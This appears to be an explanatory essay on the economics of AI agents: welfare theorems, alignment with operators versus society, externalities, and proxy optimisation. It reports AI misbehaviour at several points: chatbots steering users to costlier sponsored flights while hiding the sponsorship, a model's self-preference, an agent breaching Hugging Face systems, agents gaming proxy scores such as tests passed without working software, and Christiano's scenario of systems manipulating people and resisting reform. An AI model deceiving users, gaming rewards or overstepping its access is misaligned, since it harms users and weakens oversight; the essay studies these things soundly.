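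McAllester's equal basic income is a simpler form of redistribution. If everyone has the same income and faces the same prices, nobody would prefer someone else's purchases to their own, because they could have bought the same things. But equal incomes don't account for some people needing more than others. Suppose everyone has $7 and a patient needs a dose that takes two hours of computing. Even by spending everything, the patient can offer only $3.50 an hour. A healthy person who spends $4 on entertainment outbids the patient and still has $3 left. Sick people would need a larger basic income, or medical insurance to make up the difference.

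In McAllester's model every running process breaks even, so in this example all the revenue from sales goes to the owners of the computing hours. Equal incomes would require everyone to own an equal share of the hours, or a government that could tax the owners.

The second theorem assumes such a government. The government's transfers must be lump sums, payments that don't depend on anything people do. If it pays everyone who reports an illness, more people will report one. If it taxes computing hours, owners will supply fewer hours or hide some. To avoid these effects, it would need to know each person's circumstances without relying on anything people could change in response. The theorem also requires tastes and production to meet conditions that economists call convexity. One condition is that the cost per unit must not fall as production grows, which poorly describes AI models that cost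 a great deal to train and little to run.

A second 2026 paper, Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* on the second theorem, considers an economy in which some AI agent's abilities far exceed the capacity of institutions to check what it does and respond. In Perrier's account of redistribution, the government announces transfers, then pays them, and then people trade. The transfers are designed around what people want when they are announced. If a seller's agent can change those wants between the payment and the trade, the plan may fail even though everyone received the right amount. For example, a patient might receive the extra $4, and then a very persuasive agent might talk her into spending it on entertainment.

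Perrier also requires that the government can distinguish the outcome it intended from one that only looks the same in its data. An owner's agent could report 60 hours of computing when there are 100 and still pass every check the government knows how to make. Some rights also have no equivalent in money. A person who has lost the right to refuse an AI system's decisions may not accept any amount of goods in return, so an institution has to protect that right directly.

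These are conditions for one standard way of proving the theorem, and Perrier notes that other ways may exist. Governments also redistribute large sums today without coming close to meeting these conditions, and an imperfect transfer would still get medicine to many patients. The more serious difficulty is political. The second theorem shows that suitable transfers exist, but carrying them out requires a government that is willing to tax the owners of AI systems and able to collect the tax.

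### Alignment with an operator and alignment with society

In AI research, "alignment" usually means making an AI system pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The agents that sold the computing hours for entertainment had direct alignment but not social alignment.

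They illustrate the difference with a programmer, Mark, who builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system also increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed because he cares about polarisation, he gave the system too narrow a goal, which is a failure of direct alignment. If he learns about the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

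Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into working out what the operator wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it. Better methods for all three would have made the entertainment buyers' agents better at buying entertainment without helping the patients.

What society wants is harder to establish. Economists sometimes use a social welfare function, a formula that gives each outcome a single score. One version adds up everyone's consumption, regardless of who gets it. Valuing consumption at market prices, as McAllester does, gives the entertainment a score of 400 and the medicine 300 when the sick can pay $6. Another version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, scores an outcome only by how well off the worst-off person is. The medicine then scores higher, assuming that person is a patient who would otherwise go without it.

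Voting doesn't always settle the matter either. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining people's rankings that meets a few reasonable requirements will sometimes produce this kind of inconsistency, unless it lets one person decide everything.

Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a weaker test. People who can't agree on a complete ranking of outcomes may still agree on parts of it, for example that it is good to save lives. A system is socially aligned if it never contradicts the parts people generally agree on. Otherwise, its operator may do as they like, including taking customers from a competitor. That freedom probably covers most of what AI agents buy from each other, such as data and computing time. But people would probably agree that 50 patients should get medicine before anyone gets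 more entertainment, at least if the illness is serious.

The market for the 100 hours failed this test, but it is hard to find an agent that misbehaved. If a computing owner's agent had accepted $6 for two hours worth $8, it would have given away its principal's money. A generous owner could tell the agent to do that. Korinek and Balwit observe that the two kinds of alignment would coincide if an operator cared about everyone equally, but that such a person would become a dictator if they misjudged what other people wanted. They expect social alignment to depend mostly on laws, norms and other influences outside the relationship between an operator and an AI system.

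### Agents that do not serve the payer

The patients' agents were at least loyal. The first welfare theorem implicitly assumes such loyalty, because it treats the person who chooses a basket of goods and the person who consumes it as the same. Perrier's paper on the theorem calculates how much can go wrong when an agent makes the choice.

Let W be the value of an option to the principal, U the score the agent gives it, and D = U − W. The agent picks the option with the highest U, which may not be the one with the highest W. The principal's loss is how much lower W is for the chosen option than for the best one. Because the agent scored its choice at least as high as the best option, this loss can't exceed D for the chosen option minus D for the best one. It therefore can't exceed twice the largest absolute value of D among the options the principal could afford.

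For example, suppose one television is worth 10 to a shopper and another is worth 7. Her agent underrates the first by 2 and overrates the second by 2, so it scores them 8 and 9 and buys the second. She loses 3, which is within the limit of 4. An agent that overrated both televisions by 2 would have bought the first. An agent does harm when its errors favour some options over others, and a seller would pay for errors that favour its own product.

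When agents hire other agents, each may pursue a slightly different goal from the one that hired it, and these differences add up. If four agents in a chain each shift the score of an option by up to 1, the last agent's score may be off by 4 and the principal may lose up to 8. Shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. The calculation requires scores and welfare to be on the same scale, which is hard to arrange for something like the baker's business advice. Perrier claims only that the first theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome if an agent's gap remains uncorrected. The outcome may still be efficient.

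### Hidden second principals

Agents sometimes depart from what their users want because someone else benefits. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers that may influence an agent without its user's knowledge. An agent that appears to work for its user while favouring one of them is a "double agent". Most people don't build their own agents, so they have little chance of noticing this.

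The simplest way to influence an agent is to give it instructions that the user doesn't see. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes how companies routinely add such instructions, known as a system prompt, to what the user types. It also cites a published specification under which models should obey the platform first, then the developer, and then the user. If a platform tells its shopping agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more, the agent is no longer working entirely for the shopper.

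In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such instructions. They asked 23 models to help travellers choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour the sponsors but did not require it. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 per cent of travellers who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. When travellers asked for a different airline and the models brought up a sponsored flight anyway, Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but the models concealed the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time.

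Companies have since replaced many of these models, and the large differences between them suggest that training can make an agent more loyal. Users may also be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the products were themselves harmful. But the request helps only users who suspect a problem, and even a direct instruction can fail. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to consider only the customer's interests, the rate at which the two models recommended the sponsored flight was often above 90 per cent.

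A model may favour its maker without being instructed to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when models were told they were a fictional system called Kingo, they strongly preferred Ramp AI, the fictional company that had supposedly trained Kingo.

Advertisers can also reach an agent through the tools it uses. Many agents call outside servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and some of these servers put paid links in the results they return. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) found evidence of advertising on only 0.57 per cent of the 101,363 open servers they examined. They could not examine servers that require a login, so the true share may be higher. Only 9 per cent of the ads they collected had an explicit sponsored label, and about 65 per cent of the links hid where they led. Because the agent reads the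 results first, a user may never see a label even when there is one.

ChatGPT keeps ads more visible by showing them below its answers and separate from the text, according to an audit that Pouryousef and colleagues cite. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in September 2026. In the test, a user who clicks an ad can talk to an agent that a business sponsors. A user who remembers whose agent it is can discount its advice, as people do with a salesman in a shop.

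Companies have a strong incentive to build agents that are less loyal to their users. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) sees a conflict of interest when a company controls how an assistant behaves and also profits when people keep using it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues that profit will push platforms towards agents that serve the platform, and that companies that serve users at first may later stop. It also expects some companies to compete by offering loyal agents, which could help users escape the platforms. This competition would reward loyalty only if users could recognise it, and a traveller who never sees a cheaper flight has no reason to look for another agent.

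When advertisers fund an assistant, the price system may still be serving its paying customers, who are now the advertisers. The traveller ultimately pays through the more expensive ticket. ChatGPT shows ads on its free and low-cost tiers, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) studied the audience of those tiers. If companies reserve agents that serve only the user for people who pay more, the poor may have both less money to bid with and less loyal agents to bid for them. The flight tests point partly the other way, since most models pushed the expensive ticket harder on people who seemed able to afford it.

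## What happens to harms and benefits that nobody pays for?

An agent that is completely loyal to its principal still has no reason to avoid harming outsiders. Miller and Drexler expected markets among programs to be largely free of such externalities. In *Comparative Ecology*, they wrote that air pollution happens because nobody owns the air and it doesn't stay in one place, whereas computers "need have no analogues of air, water, lines of sight, or rainforests".

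### Why the claim can hold inside a computer

Their second-price auction for processor time shows why they were so confident. If one program values the next slice at 9 credits and another at 6, the winner pays 6, which is what the slice was worth to the program that now has to wait. The winner therefore pays in full for the delay it causes. Rent for memory works much the same way if the owner charges what the next program would have paid for the space. Making other programs wait or go without is about the only harm a program can do with these resources.

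This works only if somebody charges users for the delays they cause. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "computational tragedy of the commons" on shared AI servers, where users compete for the limited memory of graphics processors and delay everyone else in the queue. An auction could make each user pay for that delay, so Miller and Drexler's claim still holds as a description of what a well-designed market can do.

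*Markets and Computation* proposes making the market among programs continuous with the markets of human society. A program that only sells calculations to other programs can affect the rest of the world only through the electricity it uses. But an agent that orders goods and sends messages affects things that nobody owns, or that belong to people who never agreed to the trade.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that orders supplies for a company. The order changes a rival's revenue and, if the supplies matter for safety, the risk that workers bear. Economists usually treat these effects differently. When a rival loses a sale, another seller gains one, so the outcome can still be efficient. But if the agent saves money by ordering masks that let in more dust, the workers' loss may be far larger than the company's saving, and the price of the masks doesn't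 reflect that loss.

### A trade that loses $3

Suppose a task is worth $10 to a buyer and costs a seller $6. Their agents agree on a price of $8, so each principal gains $2, for a total of $4. But the task also does $7 of harm to outsiders, so society as a whole loses $3.

Both agents served their principals perfectly. Better negotiating skills would change only how the principals divide the $4. If the buyer's agent refused the deal in order to protect the outsiders, it would give up its principal's $2, and the seller could look for another buyer.

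If the $7 loss is spread over 700 outsiders, each loses a cent and may not notice. Together they would pay up to $7 to stop a trade worth only $4 to the people making it, but finding each other and agreeing on a payment would cost far more than a cent each.

Some trades that harm outsiders still benefit society overall. If the harm were $3, society would still gain $1, and a ban would prevent that gain. The agents trade in both cases because they don't count the harm.

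AI agents may make such trades more common by making trade cheaper. A trade that gains the traders $4 isn't worthwhile if arranging it takes $5 of somebody's time, but if an agent can arrange it for a cent, it becomes worthwhile for the traders, whatever it does to outsiders. Cheaper trading also allows many small trades that hurt nobody, which is a benefit. But when the traders gain only a few cents, a few cents of harm to outsiders is enough to make the trade a loss for society.

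### Power, traffic and security

The baker's agent put off a calculation until the evening to save money. If the evening's electricity comes from a coal plant and the afternoon's comes from solar panels, people downwind of the plant may lose more than the baker saves. If the coal plant runs in the afternoon instead, the delay helps them. Unless a tax or a limit on pollution makes the plant's owner pay for the smoke, the agent can't tell from the price of computing time whether waiting will harm or help these people.

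The harm to websites is more direct. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that traffic from agents can add to a site's server costs, slow its service and make abuse harder to detect. Agents may also read a page without loading the advertisements that pay for it. Charging agents could solve much of this problem, since an agent can pay a fraction of a cent for each page and a site can refuse agents that don't pay. Spam is harder to charge for, because it takes up people's attention and senders can hide who they are.

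*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) also raises the possibility that congestion could cancel out the benefits of better searching. Suppose 100 people compete for 50 jobs and each applies for five. Each employer receives ten applications on average. If everyone's agent applies for all 50 jobs, each employer receives 100. Every applicant had a reason to apply more widely, but the employers now have ten times as much to read. They may use agents of their own to read the applications, which would reduce the work but wouldn't create any jobs.

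*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment using a two-road game in which each driver slows the others down without paying for it. When 50 GPT agents received a routing tip and a one-sentence warning that others might follow it, they crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. A likely explanation is that each agent tried to avoid the crowd, and that similar reasoning led them to the same road. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. The agents bore most of the delay in this game, but on a real road they would have had human passengers.

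Agents can also damage the property of people who have no dealings with the agents' owners. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Agents that trade could do the same kind of damage, though this breach wasn't part of a trade.

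For those five days, Hugging Face could not have charged anyone for the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the general point that nobody can make an actor pay for a harm without tracing it to that actor. Tracing can be hard because an agent's bad order may result from a misleading web page, the search tool that found it, the model that relied on it, the owner who let the agent spend money and the review that missed the mistake.

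The law already gives some protection to those who deal with agents. *AI Agents and the Law* argues that if principals could keep the profits from their agents' deals but refuse the losses, people would stop dealing with agents and this kind of commerce would almost vanish. Businesses that want customers therefore have some reason to accept responsibility. That reason is much weaker when the victim is a bystander, who can't respond by refusing to deal with the business.

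### Failures that happen together

Some harms appear only when many agents do the same thing at once. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes an imagined disaster in 2028 in which every agent does what it is supposed to do. It begins with a bug at a large internet provider. Other companies' agents automatically rent replacement servers. The agents at the cloud firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack and turn customers away. Companies switch on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and the power companies' agents impose blackouts. Driverless cars lose their connections and block ambulances.

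The story is fiction, and real utilities may have more safeguards. But something similar has happened in markets on a smaller scale. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers have linked to automated trading.

Each company pays for its own replacement servers but not for the added chance that everyone's replacements fail together, which corresponds to the $3 loss. Choosing an AI model can have the same effect. The most reliable model may be the best choice for each company separately, but each company that adopts it makes the model's rare mistakes more dangerous to everyone, because more agents will make them at the same time.

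### Benefits that nobody can charge for

Now suppose a seller could add a safety check that costs $6. The check is worth $4 to the buyer and $7 to outsiders, so it would leave society $5 better off. But the buyer won't pay $6 for something worth $4, and the outsiders aren't part of the deal, so the seller doesn't add the check. Agents therefore do too little of what helps outsiders, just as they did too much of what harms them in the earlier problem.

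Safety research often benefits many companies without benefiting any one of them enough to pay for it. Suppose a study of how different companies' agents interact would cost $500,000 and save each of 1,000 companies $2,000. The study is worth $2 million, but no single company would spend $500,000 to save $2,000. A company that stood to save $600,000 would fund the study by itself, so markets do supply some public goods, but they supply too few, and large companies choose which ones.

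This may already be happening. According to the essay on Schneier's website, most published work on the risks of AI agents tells organisations how to defend themselves, and much of it comes from consultancies and cloud companies that sell such defences. Organisations will pay to protect their own systems, but they have much less reason to pay for research on failures that spread across the whole economy. The essay says that such research is a job for governments.

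Separating agent markets from the rest of the economy raises the same problem. Tomašev and colleagues argue that no single company controls how easily a crash can spread, because that depends on everyone's choices together. A bank that kept its agents out of risky markets would lose business, while its caution would protect everyone else only slightly.

Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* considers a principle from the legal scholar Richard Epstein for funding public goods that trade can't supply. Under this principle, a government may take property, including through taxes, only if the people who pay receive benefits worth at least as much. A tax of $500 on each of the 1,000 companies would pass this test, since each would save $2,000. But somebody would have to know how much each company would save, and the companies would have a reason to understate it. Miller and Drexler thought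 programs might manage without some public goods, but people can't so easily do without protection against a blackout.

### An agent that divides its computing

The agents discussed so far have been loyal to their principals. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks what prices do when agents also have a goal of their own and pursuing it puts everyone at risk. He models an economy of many small, identical firms. Each firm's owner gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing power, A. The agent uses an amount a for useful work and diverts the rest, b, to a task that raises a proxy score. For example, it might make software pass its tests without making the software work. The owner then hires workers to use whatever the agent has produced.

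After production, a disaster may strike all the firms. Its probability, q, rises with the total computing that agents divert. If it happens, people keep only a fraction ρ of what they produced. A firm can therefore expect to keep a share m = 1 − q + ρq of its profits. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and people would keep half their output, m is 0.95.

The agent cares about both its firm's expected profit and its proxy score. It diverts computing until the last unit adds as much to one as to the other:

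m × (extra profit from one more unit of useful computing) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The right-hand side is the extra proxy score from diverting one more unit. ψ is the weight the agent gives to the score, and b₀ determines how quickly the reward falls as the agent diverts more. In Pinter's main example, A is 1, ψ is 0.023 and b₀ is 0.1. If no agent diverts anything, one more unit of useful computing adds profit at a rate of 0.20, while diversion adds to the score at a rate of 0.23, so the agent starts to divert. If ψ were below 0.020, the agent would have no reason to start as long as the other agents didn't, even though it still gave the score some weight.

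Price changes limit how much computing an agent diverts. When agents everywhere divert more, firms produce less and want fewer workers at the going wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms employ them all. Because useful computing is scarcer and labour is cheaper, an extra unit of useful computing earns more profit. In the illustration, if agents diverted half of all computing, the profit from an extra unit would be 74 per cent higher than with no diversion. If there were no risk of disaster, agents would divert only about 1.4 per cent of computing.

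This works without anyone having to catch the agent cheating, which is a point in favour of markets. However, workers pay for part of it, since output and wages would both be 13 per cent lower in the same example. The restraint also depends on the agent caring about its firm's profit, which Pinter suggests it might do because the firm's revenue pays for its computing.

### How a shared risk weakens the restraint

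Pinter assumes that a disaster reduces profits but not the proxy score. For example, an agent gets credit for passing a test today even if the firm later loses the income from the software. When other agents divert more, disaster becomes more likely and m falls, so useful work counts for less in each agent's calculation. Each agent then diverts more, which raises the risk further.

Whether this settles down depends on how much further diversion each unit causes by raising the risk. If one unit causes another half unit, that half causes a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. If one unit causes more than one further unit, the rising risk outweighs the restraint from prices until useful computing becomes so scarce that some of it is worth keeping.

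The same economy can therefore end up in very different states. With Pinter's numbers, agents may divert about 3 per cent of computing or about 87 per cent:

| | Little diversion | Much diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing that agents divert | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Output before any disaster (100 = no diversion) | 99 | 66 |
| Output people can expect to keep | 86 | 1.5 |

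The agents and the technology are the same in both columns. If agents expect the others to divert little, profits look safe and useful work is worth doing. If they expect the others to divert a lot, profits will probably vanish and pursuing the proxy score is the better choice. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. A third equilibrium, at about 35 per cent, is unstable because a small error in the agents' expectations would grow and move the economy towards one of the other two.

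The results in the table are dramatic largely because they assume that the disaster destroys 99 per cent of output. Pinter also shows that there can be no second outcome if the possible loss is small enough or responds weakly enough to diversion. The feedback disappears if a disaster reduces the proxy score in the same proportion as profits.

### Too much computing, or too little

Owners also decide how much computing to install. Each owner knows that the agent will divert some of it, but treats wages and the risk of disaster as fixed, because one small firm can't change either. But when all owners expand together, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more of the new computing. The extra diversion raises the chance of disaster, which leads agents to divert still more and puts people's income at greater risk.

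None of these costs appears in an individual owner's accounts, so owners install too much. In Pinter's example they choose 1 unit of computing, while about 0.86 would be best for people. At 1 unit, a little more computing costs 0.200 and benefits its owner by 0.200, but benefits society by only 0.141.

The effect through wages matters here because the wage changes what the agents do. This is surprising, because a higher wage in itself only moves income from owners to workers. Economists don't usually count such a transfer, like the rival's lost sale, as a loss to society.

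The result can reverse when the economy has two sectors. Suppose people want a product that combines software with a device. In Pinter's example, agents in one sector, say software, divert about 61 per cent of their computing, while those in devices divert only 0.25 per cent. If device makers install more computing, they make more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce, its price rises, and the software agents return some of their computing to useful work. Adding one unit of computing to devices reduces total diversion by about 0.02 units, whereas adding one to software raises it by 0.63. Owners therefore invest too much in software and too little in devices.

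Pinter varied the weights on the proxy scores in 27 combinations. A little more investment in devices made people better off in 25 of them, but reduced total diversion in only 14 of those 25. In the other 11, the gain in production outweighed the added risk. The fall in diversion also depends on customers needing both software and devices. If they could easily replace one with the other, the price of software wouldn't rise enough to draw its agents back to useful work.

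Checking the agents more closely doesn't automatically help either. When every firm does it, useful production and wages rise, which restores some of the temptation. But people do gain if firms shift a little spending from new computing to checking, starting from the amounts the owners would choose for themselves.

### How much the model can support

Pinter had no measurements of how much computing AI agents divert, so he asked AI models for plausible numbers. Four models each gave three assessments of an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms over one year. With their central estimates, agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of computing, the yearly chance of disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, and only one outcome is possible. The shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

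These figures are reassuring mostly because of the estimates the AI models supplied. When asked how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk, most of the models gave low answers, and the calculation then added very little. Their pessimistic scenarios were far worse, and in two of the 36 the chance of disaster was about 68 and 83 per cent. Asking AI models how often AI agents misbehave is also a weak substitute for observing the agents.

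The model leaves out much of what worries critics. All wages and profits go to people, so no agent keeps any money, and the households are alike, so nobody is too poor to bid. Firms can't produce anything without human workers. The disaster in the model hits the same people who own the firms and work in them, whereas the smoke from a real power station may mostly reach people who gain nothing from the computing it powers.

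Supporters of markets can fairly say that prices restrain an agent with a bad goal even when its owner can't control it, and that cutting investment everywhere could be a mistake. The model supports critics somewhat more. It assumes that diversion endangers everyone, so it can't show that the danger is real. But if the danger is real, the model shows that prices don't restrain agents enough. In a version where owners hire workers before the agents divide the computing, the distortion through wages disappears, but owners in a one-sector economy still install too much computing because nobody charges them for the risk they add.

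## When does rewarding what can be measured stop helping people?

The agents in Pinter's model pursued a proxy score that their owners did not want. But buyers often choose proxies themselves, because a contract can reward only what somebody can check. Suppose a school hires a tutoring agent because it wants its pupils to learn to think through unfamiliar problems and to keep that ability for life. Nobody can tell at the end of term whether the agent has succeeded, so the school pays for something it can count, such as test scores.

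Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover every situation that could arise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why nearly all contracts are incomplete. People can't foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee takes time and money. Some things matter to both sides, but no court could verify them. Designers face similar limits when they decide what to reward an AI system for. OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle a few targets without finishing the race.

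Paying more for the measurable part of a job can make the rest of it worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time preparing pupils for the test and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. A garage that pays its mechanics for each repair has a similar problem, because it can count repairs but can't easily check whether the customer's car needed them.

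A fixed salary works best for someone who has other reasons to do the job well. A worker who is paid for each box she carries will walk around a vase in her path, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield contrast her with a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes and so ignores the vase. The contrast was sharper in 2018 than it is now, because today's AI agents have learned from human writing that people don't want their vases broken. But an agent can know what its principal wants and still do something else, as the assistants did when they recommended the expensive sponsored flights.

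### Purchases and profits as proxies

A standard economic remedy for incomplete contracts is to sell the whole business to the agent, who then keeps all the profit and so has a reason to look after everything that affects it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest something similar for AI. A system that labels photographs for a social network could get part of its reward from the network's overall results, including bad publicity, so that an offensive label would count against it. This would catch many mistakes that a narrow reward misses, but profit is itself a proxy for what customers gain.

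A purchase shows that the buyer preferred the product to the money at that moment, given what they knew. For bread, this is good evidence that the product is worth having, because a customer who dislikes the loaf can go to another baker tomorrow. A purchase is much weaker evidence when the product's quality takes years to show, when the seller has shaped the buyer's judgement, or when the product creates the craving it satisfies.

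Suppose a man pays $30 a month for a game that costs $5 a month to run. An AI agent adjusts the game to keep him playing, and he later thinks a month of it was worth $2 to him. The company makes a $25 profit, and under Miller and Drexler's rule the game has added $25 of value. But by the player's later judgement, the company spent $5 to make something worth $2, so the two of them together are $3 worse off, even though the company didn't lie to him or steal from him.

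His later judgement is a proxy too, since people sometimes regret sensible purchases. But the difference between $25 and −$3 is too large to ignore if agents become good at creating it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes systems that recommend articles and videos as perhaps the clearest case so far. These systems often maximise clicks or viewing time, which has contributed to clickbait, misinformation and addiction.

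### Christiano's argument

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that failures of this kind could gradually take control of society away from people. In his example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder to do by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies, so it improves the campaign's persuasion far more than the help.

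To use this power, people will give AI systems measurable goals that stand in for what they care about. Companies will pursue profit, and police forces will try to reduce complaints. These goals will serve people fairly well at first, because the easiest ways to meet them are often honest. A tutoring company, for example, can make more money by teaching better. As the systems search more widely, they will also find ways to improve the numbers without helping anyone. Christiano expects that companies will eventually make their profits mostly by "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft".

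For a while people will notice these problems and fix them. If the tutoring agent drills pupils on last year's questions, the school can write a new test. But as the economy becomes more complex, people will no longer understand it well enough to find the right fixes, so they will ask AI systems to do it. Those systems also learn by trial and error, and somebody has to measure their success. An AI system asked to design better tests might be rewarded when fewer parents complain, and it could achieve this by reassuring the parents instead of improving the tests.

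By then a large reform would lower the measured results of millions of AI systems, and Christiano expects their combined efforts to work against it. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people would really be getting richer for a while and the systems would be good at making things look prosperous. A country that slowed down would also fall behind its rivals.

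Christiano was describing what might happen if people fail to make AI systems that try to do what their users intend. In reply to comments on the essay, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Few people would dispute that proxies fail and that people then have to repair them, but the claim that repairs will stop keeping up with the failures is controversial.

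### One hundred hours of teaching

Suppose the tutoring agent has 100 hours with a class. It spends *a* hours on test practice and *b* hours on unfamiliar problems, and the pupils' welfare is √a + √b. The square roots mean that each extra hour of either activity helps less than the one before. The school rewards the agent only for *a*.

| | Test practice (a) | Unfamiliar problems (b) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
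| At the start | 20 | 40 | 10.8 |
| After filling the idle hours | 60 | 40 | 14.1 |
| After taking 20 hours from b | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| With one hour of b left | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| At the end | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At the start 40 hours are idle, so the agent can add test practice without giving anything up. Using all 40 for practice brings welfare to 14.1, almost exactly the level reached by the best possible split, 50 hours of each. After that, every extra hour of practice must come from time spent on the unfamiliar problems.

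The damage is small at first. Moving from 60 to 80 hours of test practice raises the agent's score by a third and lowers welfare by about 5 per cent, which a school could easily miss. Switching the last hour from unfamiliar problems (*b*) to test practice does far more harm, because the extra practice adds 0.05 to welfare and the loss of *b* takes away 1. The score rises throughout, but the pupils are worse off than they were at the start once less than about three quarters of an hour of *b* is left.

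### When the harm is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied the general case, in which people value many things and the reward covers only some of them. Resources are scarce, so after a certain point having more of one thing means having less of another. They proved that if the agent's search for a higher reward settles, everything the reward leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. If something left out were still above its minimum, the agent could raise its score by moving resources from it to something the reward covers, so the search would not yet have settled.

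This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level of something may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which welfare eventually falls below any level one cares to name:

- **Far-reaching changes must be impossible or harmful.** If the agent keeps changing the world in any one direction, it must eventually run out of resources or push welfare below the chosen level. Diminishing returns can ensure this, because further gains in what the reward covers then become too small to make up for what people lose.
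- **Something outside the reward must be able to fall far enough.** Hours of teaching can't fall below zero, but a polluted river can become much more polluted.

If both conditions hold, neither the agent's method nor the choice of what to reward makes a difference, as long as the reward leaves out something that can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated this with a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and community well-being. Whichever two of these the designers rewarded, welfare eventually fell below its starting level.

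The tutoring example doesn't meet these conditions, since √a + √b can't fall below zero, yet the pupils still end up worse off. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the first condition is too strong because it excludes every case, like this one, in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth also considers it too weak, because it doesn't guarantee harm when the neglected things can't fall very far.

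Neth proposes a simpler condition, "Actual Balance". It requires that something the reward leaves out is currently above its minimum, and that every possible situation with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present one. The class meets this condition because it starts with 40 hours of unfamiliar problems and a welfare of 10.8, and its welfare can't exceed 10 with no hours of them. Fully pursuing the reward is therefore certain to leave the pupils worse off than they were.

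If the class had started with only 20 hours of each activity, its welfare would have been 8.9, so ending at 10 would have been an improvement, though a much smaller one than the school could have had. A crude proxy can therefore help a bad school even if it harms a good one. Similarly, in markets, agents that pursue sales may do a lot of good where people lack basic goods, and more harm where people already have much that nobody sells, such as trust between neighbours.

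### What customers can correct

The theorems describe what happens in the long run when a single process pursues a fixed reward, but not when it happens. NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), though one concern in its review was how far the result applies to real settings.

Markets differ from the model because customers can leave. If parents can see that pupils no longer learn to reason, a rival company can win the parents over by bringing back the 40 hours, and the market then rewards *b* as well as *a*. Competition between sellers therefore protects what buyers notice and care about. It gives little protection to a skill whose absence shows only years later, and none to the river unless somebody makes the polluter pay.

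People can also change the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that welfare can keep rising if people always reward whatever currently does the most good for the resources it uses, and change the reward before the agent has gone too far. In the example, the school could reward unfamiliar problems once practice reached 60 hours, and stop when each activity had 50 hours. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources, change things faster than people can react, or prevent people from changing its reward.

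Neth points out that this remedy requires people to measure the things they used a proxy to avoid measuring. A less demanding one is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse. The school would then need to know only whether its pupils were doing better or worse overall, but even that may be hard to tell when the decline is 5 per cent and the test scores are excellent.

### Is this time different?

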